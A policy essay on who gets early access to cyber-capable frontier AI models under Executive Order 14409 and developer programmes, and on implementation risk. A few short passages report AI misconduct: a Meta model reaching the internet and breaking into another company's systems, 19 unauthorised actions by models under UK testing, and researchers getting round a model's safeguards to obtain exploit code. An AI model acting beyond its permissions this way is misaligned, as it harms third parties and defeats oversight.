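# Who Gets Early Access to Frontier AI: Implementation Risk in National AI Security Programmes

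## How national AI security programmes give access to frontier models

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. In 2026 several of these models became so good at finding software flaws that their developers, and soon afterwards the US government, began deciding who could use them first. National AI security programmes grew out of those decisions. They give chosen organisations early access, which is permission to use a model before its general release, so that these organisations can find and repair security flaws before attackers find them. US officials call these organisations trusted partners. Operators, the organisations that run critical infrastructure such as banks, hospitals and water utilities, own much of what needs protecting.

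The order of access matters because a model that finds flaws for defenders to patch can also find them for attackers to exploit. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported using an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system used to run firewalls, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Defenders who get such a model before attackers have a comparable one can use the head start to fix flaws. An organisation that first gets the model at general release has no head start of its own, though it may still benefit if its software suppliers had one.

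The problem recurs with every release because "frontier" is a relative term. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes it as a moving benchmark. Companies have noticed the stakes, and by early June organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

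### The developers' own programmes

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven outside launch partners. Three run large clouds (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), three design chips or devices (NVIDIA, Broadcom and Apple), and three sell networking or security products (Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The other two are the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, and the bank JPMorganChase. Of the eleven, only JPMorganChase is an operator in the sense above. Anthropic's reason for starting with large technology firms was that their systems make up a very large part of the shared attack surface, so one repair can protect many users downstream. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Press accounts at the time, such as Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to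 verified users* (2026), put the number with access at about 40; Anthropic later counted roughly 50 initial partners.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits run out, participants pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens. They can access the model directly or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services.

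On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new members came from 15 countries and brought the total to about 200, but Anthropic declined to name them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). They included power, water and healthcare organisations. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA were also among them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The expansion brings access much closer to the operators who need protection, but without names, outsiders cannot tell whether a member is a national grid company or a small-town utility.

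Since 6 October, security teams have been able to apply to an expanded Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers and covers Anthropic's most capable models. Glasswing members move into the Specialized Access tier. In August, when Anthropic published *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the program covered only its Opus and Sonnet models.

OpenAI relied on applications from the start. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited partnership scheme for organisations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. By May there were three levels of access, which OpenAI described in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard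 safeguards. Vetted defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches. A smaller group got a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, for attacking systems they had permission to test.

OpenAI's examples show how the access levels differ. At the default level, a user who asks for a working exploit of a published flaw gets a refusal or a harmless substitute. A vetted defender gets the exploit, but needs GPT-5.5-Cyber to run it against a live target. OpenAI did not intend the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5, so the levels differ mostly in what users are permitted to do. In the original Glasswing, by contrast, members had a model that the public could not use at all.

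OpenAI may also limit its more permissive models where it cannot see who is using them and why, especially when customers come through a third-party platform. This could matter to small operators, since a community bank that buys its security from a contractor is likely to reach the models through such a platform.

### The government's testing agreements

The US government had its own agreements with developers before June. On 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed earlier ones. Under these agreements CAISI tests models before their public release. NIST reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had already completed more than 40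 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the models can do when unrestricted. CAISI measures capabilities and risks but does not repair software.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, the same day Anthropic widened Glasswing. The full text is in the Federal Register, under the title *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

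Section 2(c)(iii) of the order gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber-defence agency, 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would make security tools easier to get for federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". The clause covers frontier models only "where appropriate", and the order contains no test of what is appropriate. CISA could therefore comply by offering a small utility ordinary scanning services and no frontier model.

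Section 2(d) required the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within the same 30 days, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators. Its job is to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm those found, and distribute patches in order of priority. The White House launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, in July. Operators can benefit from a clearinghouse without having access to a model, because they receive the patches.

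Section 3(a) requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. They must also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", the category on which the other provisions depend. The NSA's director designates these models after consulting other officials. Agencies may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

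Section 3(b) sets out a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to select those partners. The public gets access last. The 30-day limit applies only to the government's access. The order sets no minimum or maximum for the period when only the government and partners have access, which would give defenders their head start.

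Negotiation shaped the length of the government's access. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, pointed out that a developer can still decline to hand over a model but cannot decline the label, which rests on a benchmark the developer can neither see nor contest. Breaking Defense (2026) interprets the order the same way. The Center for American Progress calls the framework voluntary in name only, citing the restrictions that officials placed on Anthropic and OpenAI models later in June. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases, according to CNBC's report *The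 Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Judging by the text alone, Koopman is right about the label. Whether the framework is voluntary in name only depends on what happens to a developer who refuses. Section 3(c) limits only the powers that section 3 might seem to create and does not affect other laws, such as export controls.

Agencies must carry out the order within existing appropriations. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a small operator such as a rural hospital has no claim under it if it never receives a tool. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found it unclear how agencies would pay for the clearinghouse or for expanded services to states and localities, and noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for fiscal year 2027.

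Officials finished the section 3(b) framework by early August and went over it with industry on 4 August, but the White House did not plan to publish it (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). People who know its contents say it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. One of them told Nolan (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026) that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" had a clear definition. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner published *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The order remains the fullest public statement of the rules.

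### Who does what

| Actor | Part in access |
|---|---|
| National Security Agency | Helps build the classified benchmark; its director decides which models are covered; also uses frontier models itself |
| CISA | Issues the guidance meant to bring tools to civilian agencies, states and small operators; helps design the benchmark and framework |
| Treasury | Forms the clearinghouse; shares responsibility for the benchmark and framework |
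| National Cyber Director | White House adviser whom the other agencies must consult on CISA's guidance, the clearinghouse, the framework and each designation |
| Developers | Choose whether to submit a model; help select trusted partners; run their own access programmes |
| Contractors, cloud providers and security vendors | Have no role of their own in the order; carry models, or products built on them, to customers |
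| Operators | May join the clearinghouse; receive patches, tools and sometimes a model |

The order refers to agencies, the AI industry and operators, but the contractors' row matters because a good deal of access in practice runs through intermediaries, the firms through which others reach a model. OpenAI has said that it works with security vendors because they can turn a model's capability into protection for customers. Vendors may well be the only workable route for a hospital without security engineers, but the hospital's protection then depends on another firm's commercial choice.

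### Access for governments, for evaluators and for defenders

Discussions of "access" tend to run together three things that call for different versions of a model and serve different people.

Governments want access to frontier models partly so that they can use them. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models" (Defense One, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). Access could mean using a company's service, running a copy inside a government network, or testing the security of classified systems. The NSA has reportedly used Mythos for defence, to test the security of US military networks, but also to see how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A presidential memorandum of 5 June directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their own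 staff, a firmer instruction than the "where appropriate" that applies to rural hospitals.

Access can also differ between agencies of the same government. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that in late April the NSA and CAISI had Mythos Preview, but CISA, which would soon have to help small operators, did not.

To report on a model, independent evaluators need early access to it with its safeguards off, and the freedom to publish unfavourable findings. No clause of the order gives them this access. Under 3(a), outside researchers can expect at most to see some of the government's assessments. Developers do hire private testers. Meta used a firm called Irregular, whose misconfigured test let a Meta model reach the internet and break into another company's systems, so there are reasons to be careful about who gets a model with its safeguards off.

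CAISI does similar work from inside the government, and its independence has become less certain. In its *CAISI Letter* (2026), the Office of Senator Budd took up reports that the centre had received orders to stop publishing its test findings. By November it had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its officials had also received a request to report informally to a White House office, as PBS News reported in *AP sources* (2026). (The centre now has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.)

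The United Kingdom links testing and government access more closely. Its AI Security Institute, a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, evaluates frontier models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the NSA's British counterparts have said they get access to Mythos Preview through the institute. The institute also publishes awkward findings. In July it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with key cyber safeguards switched off, and disclosed 19 unauthorised actions the models had taken against real people and organisations. The weakness of Britain's access is that it depends on American models. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner under the US framework, and Conner lists as an open question whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments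 at all.

A defender needs working access to a model for long enough to scan its own systems, confirm the findings and install repairs, as well as the staff and money to do so. A short test in a secure government facility gives a water utility none of these. Two clauses of the order could give defenders access to a model, but the order does not link them. Section 2(c)(iii) names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities but sets no date by which any of them must have a model. Section 3(b)(iii) provides for access before general release but leaves the government and the developers to decide who gets it.

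## Implementation risk: what can change between an order and its effect

Implementation risk is the chance that a programme, once carried out, has different effects from those promised in its founding document. For example, Executive Order 14409 requires CISA to help rural hospitals get certain tools. Before a hospital can repair a server with one of them, several agencies, an AI developer and usually a contractor have to act. Any of them can change who benefits, even if the order is never amended.

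Programmes can also disappoint for reasons other than implementation. Implementation is at fault if the people running the programme could have produced a different result with the same text, budget and attackers. A bad policy fails even when everyone follows it exactly. For example, if hospitals get no frontier model because the policy says "where appropriate", the drafting is at fault. An external threat can also defeat a well-run programme, for instance when criminals get a comparable model months earlier than expected and defenders lose their head start.

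Under-funding is harder to separate from implementation risk. If an office can process 50 applications a month and receives 500, most applicants will wait, and money would fix that. But which 50 go first depends on implementation. CISA faced both kinds of problem in June. More than a thousand staff had left, including key experts in AI security, Cybersecurity Dive reported, although the acting director, Nick Andersen, insisted that the agency was ready. In Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026), the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz warned of a gap between the administration's AI policy and its implementation, which he blamed on the loss of talent and the administration's willingness to change its approach quickly if the president's views shift. A bigger budget might slowly replace the talent, but it would not prevent those policy changes.

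### Seventy agreements

The classic study of the problem is Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1973), about a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California. In 1966 the Economic Development Administration pledged about $23 million for public works and business loans there. Three years later it had spent only a small part of the money and created few jobs, although hardly anyone had opposed the programme. Pressman and Wildavsky attributed the failure to the number of separate agreements the programme needed, which they counted as 70.

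Suppose a programme needs *n* agreements, each of which succeeds independently with probability *p*. The chance that all of them succeed is *p* to the power *n*. With 70 agreements and *p* = 0.99, that is about 0.49. With *p* = 0.95, the chance falls below one half by the fourteenth agreement and is about 0.03 by the seventieth, so the programme would nearly always fail even though each participant is very likely to agree.

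Many large programmes work, although the formula, taken literally, implies that almost none do. Elinor Bowen addressed this discrepancy in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox* (1982). The formula assumes that each agreement gets one chance and is independent of the rest, but officials who are refused usually ask again. If each of the 70 agreements gets two tries at 0.95, the chance of completing them all rises from 0.03 to about 0.84. Officials also bargain over many agreements at once. If they group the 70 into ten packages with a 0.95 chance each, the overall chance is about 0.60. Agreements also influence one another, because people like to join a programme that seems to be succeeding. If all 70 succeeded or failed together, the overall chance would be 0.95.

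Bowen's objections are sound, and the formula is unsuitable as a forecast. But these ways around the problem have drawbacks. Negotiating seventy agreements one at a time, at a week each, takes 16 months even if nobody refuses, and a head start may not last that long. Bargaining in packages is faster, but the negotiating parties can ask for changes in return for their consent, and community banks are rarely among them.

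Multiplying the probabilities is more useful for a single operator, which does need every step to work. An organisation might have to qualify for access, pass a security review, sign a contract, connect the model to its systems and free up staff to act on the findings. If, to use invented figures, large firms had a 0.95 chance at each step and small ones 0.7, about 77 of 100 large firms would end up with a model they can use, compared with about 17 of 100 small ones. The real gap could be smaller, since a utility with one good security engineer will probably do well at several of the steps. Still, a disadvantage that looks tolerable at each step can become very large by the end, and second tries widen the gap if only large firms have the resources for them.

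### Four ways to get the same short list

Four outcomes could leave a security programme serving a narrow group:

- **Exclusion by rule:** eligibility conditions keep organisations out.
- **Capture:** an industry steers the programme towards its own interest and away from the public's.
- **Delay:** access comes too late to be of use to those who have to wait for it.
- **Dependence on few vendors:** organisations can reach the model only through a small number of suppliers.

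A list of users does not show what changed between an order and its effect. Suppose a government offers a flaw-finding model to 1,000 water utilities, and six months later only ten large ones are using it. A rule may require a round-the-clock security team, which only ten utilities have. The ten may have lobbied the ministry to admit only members of a committee they control, although many smaller utilities could have used the model safely. The ministry may have approved all 1,000, but new contracts take nine months to sign, so only the ten with an existing contract have the model working. Or the developer may sell the model through a single cloud company, and only ten utilities are its customers.

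Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Relaxing the eligibility rule would help a utility that the rule excludes, but one waiting for a contract would need faster purchasing. To distinguish between the explanations, an investigator would need the eligibility rules, a record of who asked for them, the dates of approval and first use, and the terms of sale. Several explanations may be true at once, since lobbyists can ask for a rule and slow purchasing favours vendors that already hold contracts. The short list may also be deliberate and sensible, if the ten utilities serve most of the population.

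### What became of the order's deadlines

The order set eight tasks with due dates. The 30-day tasks were due on 2 July and the 60-day tasks on 1 August. "None known" in the table means no public record links a completed action to the task. An agency may have done the work without announcing it.

| Task and lead agency | Due | When done | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) Committee on National Security Systems: prioritise the defence of military and intelligence systems | 2 July | None known; a related presidential memorandum came out about 12 June | The memorandum, which does not cite the order |
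| 2(b) Department of War: prioritise the defence of its own systems | 2 July | None known | None known |
| 2(c) CISA: issue directives and guidance, including on access for small operators | 2 July | Directive on patching, 10 June; none known on operators' access to models | The directive and guidance for carrying it out |
| 2(d) Treasury: form the clearinghouse | 2 July | Announced 14 July, already operating | The announcement, without the names of outside participants |
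| 2(e) Office of Management and Budget: look for grant money | 2 July | None known | None known |
| 2(f) Office of Personnel Management: expand cybersecurity hiring through the US Tech Force | 1 August | None known; such hiring had begun by April | Recruitment from before the order |
| 3(a) Treasury, NSA and CISA: classified benchmark and threshold | 1 August | None known | Nothing; the metrics are undisclosed |
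| 3(b) Treasury, NSA and CISA: voluntary framework | 1 August | Reportedly on time; an official confirmed it on 3 August | Nothing official |

CISA moved quickest, announcing a binding directive on 10 June, eight days after the signing, that tells federal agencies to repair the riskiest flaws first and defer the rest (CISA, 2026). According to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, the agency said the directive reflects the order's priorities. The directive ranks flaws by four criteria: whether the affected system is exposed to the public, whether attackers can fully automate the attack, whether they can take control of the system, and whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw. If a flaw meets all four, agencies must fix it within three days and check whether an intruder got in before the fix.

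Issuing the directive took eight days, but agencies have 180 days to start meeting its repair times. Their deadline is 7 December, more than six months after the president signed the order. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can keep to a three-day limit and expects it to apply often. CISA's Chris Butera said that only 1% of the flaws at one large agency fell into the three-day group, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Butera's figure is reassuring, but it comes from one agency, and 1% of a fast-growing number of flaws can still be a lot of work.

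The directive binds only federal agencies. A rural hospital can copy its method for deciding what to repair first, but the directive gives it no tool or model. In June, Andersen also promised federal partners access to an AI platform within days. CISA's visible early work therefore went mostly to the government's own systems. Axios described the 2 July task as ensuring that hospitals, banks and utilities had access to the latest AI models. Anyone who expected that has reason to be disappointed, but the order's wording is so much weaker that it is hard to say CISA broke the order.

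The order's wording makes several other tasks almost impossible to check. The Committee on National Security Systems had to "prioritize" cyber defence by taking "appropriate and expeditious action". The nearest public step is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which re-established the committee and gave it 60 days to issue a roadmap. ExecutiveGov places the memorandum a week after the president's 5 June memorandum on AI, so the roadmap was due around 11 August, well after the order's own date.

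The budget office only had to determine whether any grant money was available. According to the Federal Register text, that money would go to applicants who develop tools for finding flaws. An operator that needs help using such tools would have to seek that help elsewhere.

The hiring task is also difficult to judge because recruitment alone would not prove that the order had expanded anything. Nextgov's *OPM seeks cybersecurity talent to join Tech Force* (2026) shows that the government was already recruiting cybersecurity staff through Tech Force in April, for two-year terms. The scheme's initial goal was 1,000 recruits in all fields. The administration had earlier pushed out more than 19,500 technology, data and cybersecurity workers.

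Officials announced the clearinghouse on 14 July, 42 days after the signing and 12 days after the deadline. The law firm K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) confirms the date. The delay may be smaller than it looks, because The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* describes the clearinghouse as already operating by then. It was taking in and checking flaws, but its administrators were still building a way to pass them on without leaks. The participating open-source organisations and infrastructure providers were not named, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*. A senior official said that the clearinghouse depended on a 2015 law due to expire in September, and that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". Renewal needs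 Congress's consent, which is the sort of agreement that Pressman and Wildavsky counted, and an executive order cannot secure it by setting a deadline.

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the framework for early access had met its 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House withheld the text and would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the testing metrics were also undisclosed.

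This looks like Bowen's package bargaining, including its drawback. The order required six government offices to help design the framework with developers, and they finished within 60 days. Outsiders had less say. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the text published. Those developers may have been left out because the framework would exempt open models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. But without seeing the text, developers cannot be sure that the exemption covers a model they are planning.

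The framework had the latest due date of the actions required by the June order, and the Center for American Progress calls it the final one, but the tasks due earlier may not all have been finished. Agencies working on that order have produced a directive, a clearinghouse and a framework within about two months. The administration did worse with its December 2025 order against state AI laws. Three tasks were due on 11 March, and more than a month later agencies had neither completed nor announced them, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026).

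### The White House AI task force

By August, lawmakers were criticising the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). On 4 October President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a new body to coordinate the federal government's dealings with critical infrastructure organisations, AI firms and civil society groups. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported concerns about the body's expertise and its ability to work with partners. It also found CISA "nowhere to be seen" in the project, though in June Andersen had boasted that anyone searching for the agency's name would "see us all over that executive order".

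A coordinating body could help by settling many questions in one office, which would mean fewer separate agreements. But it could make things worse if it doesn't include CISA. The order gives CISA the job of bringing tools to small operators, so a utility might have to deal with two federal bodies, and the one closer to the president would lack the staff who know the utility's problems. The coordinating body might also hear mostly from firms that can afford staff in Washington, though there is no evidence yet that this has happened.

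CISA's absence from the project at its launch is weak evidence about who will do the work later. The June order similarly omitted CAISI, although it required officials to consult the head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. At the time, Ilona Cohen of the security company HackerOne said people would ask whether CAISI's role was "being reduced or simply redefined". But CAISI has declined since then, which is a reason to take CISA's omission seriously. Unless the president amends the order, CISA remains responsible for the clause on hospitals, banks and utilities, whether or not it is on the task force.

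## "Trusted partner" status: who chooses and whom the rules leave out

Executive Order 14409 lets developers and the government choose trusted partners together, but it doesn't define trust. The text published by the White House states only the purpose of early access, which is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order sets rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and nondisclosure for the government's own access, but lists none for the partners, who get the same model after the government.

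"Trusted" can mean that an organisation has proved who it is. OpenAI's Trusted Access programme started with automated identity checks. The word can also mean that an organisation has shown it can keep a dangerous tool secure, for instance by limiting which staff use it and logging what they do. Anthropic asked for something like this when it set security requirements for the organisations that joined Glasswing in June. "Trusted" can also mean only that the people choosing already know the organisation as a customer, supplier or contractor.

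An organisation can be trusted in one of these ways and not in the others. A rural water utility can prove its identity in minutes without having met anyone from an AI company. Edward Snowden had a security clearance and worked for one of the NSA's best-known contractors when he took the agency's files in 2013. Familiarity is still useful, and a selector with two weeks to draw up a list will sensibly start with organisations whose work it has seen. But the resulting list will consist mostly of organisations the selector already knows.

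### How each requirement shortens the list

A community bank that wants a covered model before general release has nobody to apply to under the order. It has to be nominated, and a developer can only nominate organisations it has heard of. Glasswing was invitation-only when Mythos 5 came out. Anthropic and OpenAI had often included major enterprise customers in their programmes, according to CNBC's report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*.

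Existing customers also have an account and a contract in place. Bloomberg reported that 20 partners got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 through Bedrock, Amazon's service for reaching AI models, according to The Stack. A bank that used another cloud company would first have needed an account and contract with Amazon. In August Anthropic began letting its enterprise customers have Mythos 5 scan code they own. They receive a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes, but have no direct access to the model. This lowers the risk of misuse, so Anthropic can offer the service to many more organisations. It is less useful to a small bank, because other companies own most of the software the bank runs.

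The government has not said whether trusted partners need security clearances. If they do, the list will be much shorter, because an American company cannot apply for a facility clearance on its own. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company and show that it needs classified information for its work. Investigators then check the company's senior managers and any foreign ownership, and if the company will store classified material, its premises need approval too. Passing these checks is some evidence of reliability, but because of the sponsorship rule, nearly all the companies that have passed them have government work.

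Nationality rules cause problems even in organisations that are otherwise eligible. In June the government barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from two Anthropic models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to check users' nationality. Security companies often have teams of mixed nationality, and they would have to divide the work by nationality or keep the whole team off the model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quoted a warning that a blunt restriction could "hurt defenders, slow patching, fracture teams".

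Many compliance costs are fixed, so they burden small organisations most. If meeting a developer's security requirements cost a hypothetical $300,000 a year, that would be 0.1% of a $300 million technology budget but 30% of a $1 million one. The requirements could still be reasonable, because a careless partner might let criminals use the model.

Some organisations could meet every technical condition and still be unable to sign the contract. Many American cities and public utilities cannot lawfully promise to cover a supplier's losses, and public-records laws can conflict with a nondisclosure agreement. A volunteer open-source project may have no legal entity to sign a contract. Data terms can also be a problem. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), and a hospital would want legal advice before agreeing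 to that for any system that holds patient records.

| Requirement | What it reveals about risk | What else it selects for |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination by a developer | Little, unless the developer checks its nominees | Being known to a developer |
| Existing customer status | Something, if the developer has reviewed past use | Earlier purchases, sometimes from one cloud company |
| Clearances and cleared premises | Something about staff and physical security | Prior government business |
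| Nationality | Little about any one user; something about exposure to foreign governments | Firms whose whole team is American |
| Security standards | The most, if someone tests them | Size, because the costs are largely fixed |
| Capacity to sign the terms | Who would pay after an accident | Private companies with lawyers |

Of the requirements, clearance is most closely tied to prior government business and security standards to risk. A government that wanted small operators on the list could keep the security standards and help those operators pay to meet them, but funding would not help an operator that needs a sponsor or an introduction.

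### From the June shutdown to the July releases

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after President Trump signed the order. They share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The directive gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Because the directive took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, the company suspended both models for everyone.

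Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the government's action to a report by Amazon researchers who had got round the model's safeguards. Their prompts led it to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tried the same tasks on less capable models. Several found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but some outsiders shared its doubts. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

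Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could release the model to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The new group was entirely American and smaller than Glasswing's membership of about 200. Semafor reported that it had more than 100 institutions, including major corporations and government agencies, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*.

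Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it was the version with more safeguards. Officials may have worried more about a model that anyone could use than about a stronger one restricted to organisations they had approved. As a result, a small firm that relied on Fable 5 had to wait longer for access than a large partner did for the more dangerous model.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone the same Friday, but instead gave it to about 20 customers, whom it did not name. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the government had asked for a limited preview and that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with officials, which would mean OpenAI still chose the customers itself. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a memo quoted by Park in *The Federal Gate*. That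 would give officials the final say. Altman's version is probably closer to what happened, since he was explaining the arrangement to the people who had to carry it out.

The government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. The company was still negotiating the return of Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad. The administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). On 8 July, the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, 12 days after the preview began.

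The government may also have taken a lasting role in choosing partners. CNBC reported on 17 July that the government would have to explicitly approve each partner in future releases through Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar consortium. Its source said that Gold Eagle, the new clearinghouse, would put the White House in charge of those decisions. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, concluded that power had passed from the companies to the government. That conclusion rests on anonymous sources, and the White House says that companies decide the timing and scope of their releases, but the June approvals make CNBC's report plausible.

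### What is known about the list

By mid-October the government had not published a list of trusted partners or the criteria for becoming one, and Conner still counted access among the open questions. Axios reported in August that only companies taking part in the framework would get its details. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at the White House meeting on 4 August, and that much of the industry did not know who the trusted partners were. Nextgov reported that Tim Kosiba of the NSA discussed the testing programme later that month but did not say which companies were participating.

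Some of the framework's terms have leaked. During the government's 30-day review, officials must keep models in high-security environments, limit employees' access and keep detailed logs of who uses them, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Several officials take part in each review, so no single office controls it. These rules for reviewers are sensible and follow proven security practice, but Axios could not find out what the framework requires of partners.

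The public has only rough numbers, and the figures for the GPT-5.6 preview, the return of Mythos 5 and Glasswing describe different groups. In August, De Mooy (2026) put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. She called the arrangement an industrial policy without accountability and predicted that researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups would never have the standing to negotiate a place. "Never" is probably too strong, because security teams have been able to apply directly to Anthropic's expanded verification programme since October. But applicants cannot tell whether they need officials' approval as well as Anthropic's.

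The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership in September as perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Without criteria, a company has no security standard to work towards and cannot tell if it has no chance of joining. It can look for someone in Washington who knows more, and large companies usually already employ such people.

Secrecy also makes it impossible to rule out favouritism. The Center for American Progress pointed out that the administration could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, leave out its Democratic counterpart, and tell nobody. This was a hypothetical, and the Center gave no evidence that anything similar had happened. A published rule that partners must operate or defend critical infrastructure would help prevent such favouritism.

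Britain's experience suggests that the unwritten rules can change quickly. Its AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. Citing a Reuters report, Linford (2026) writes in *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* that Washington later asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute, then dropped the request in October. If even the institute can lose and regain access within months, a foreign hospital or bank has little basis for planning.

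### How voluntary is the framework?

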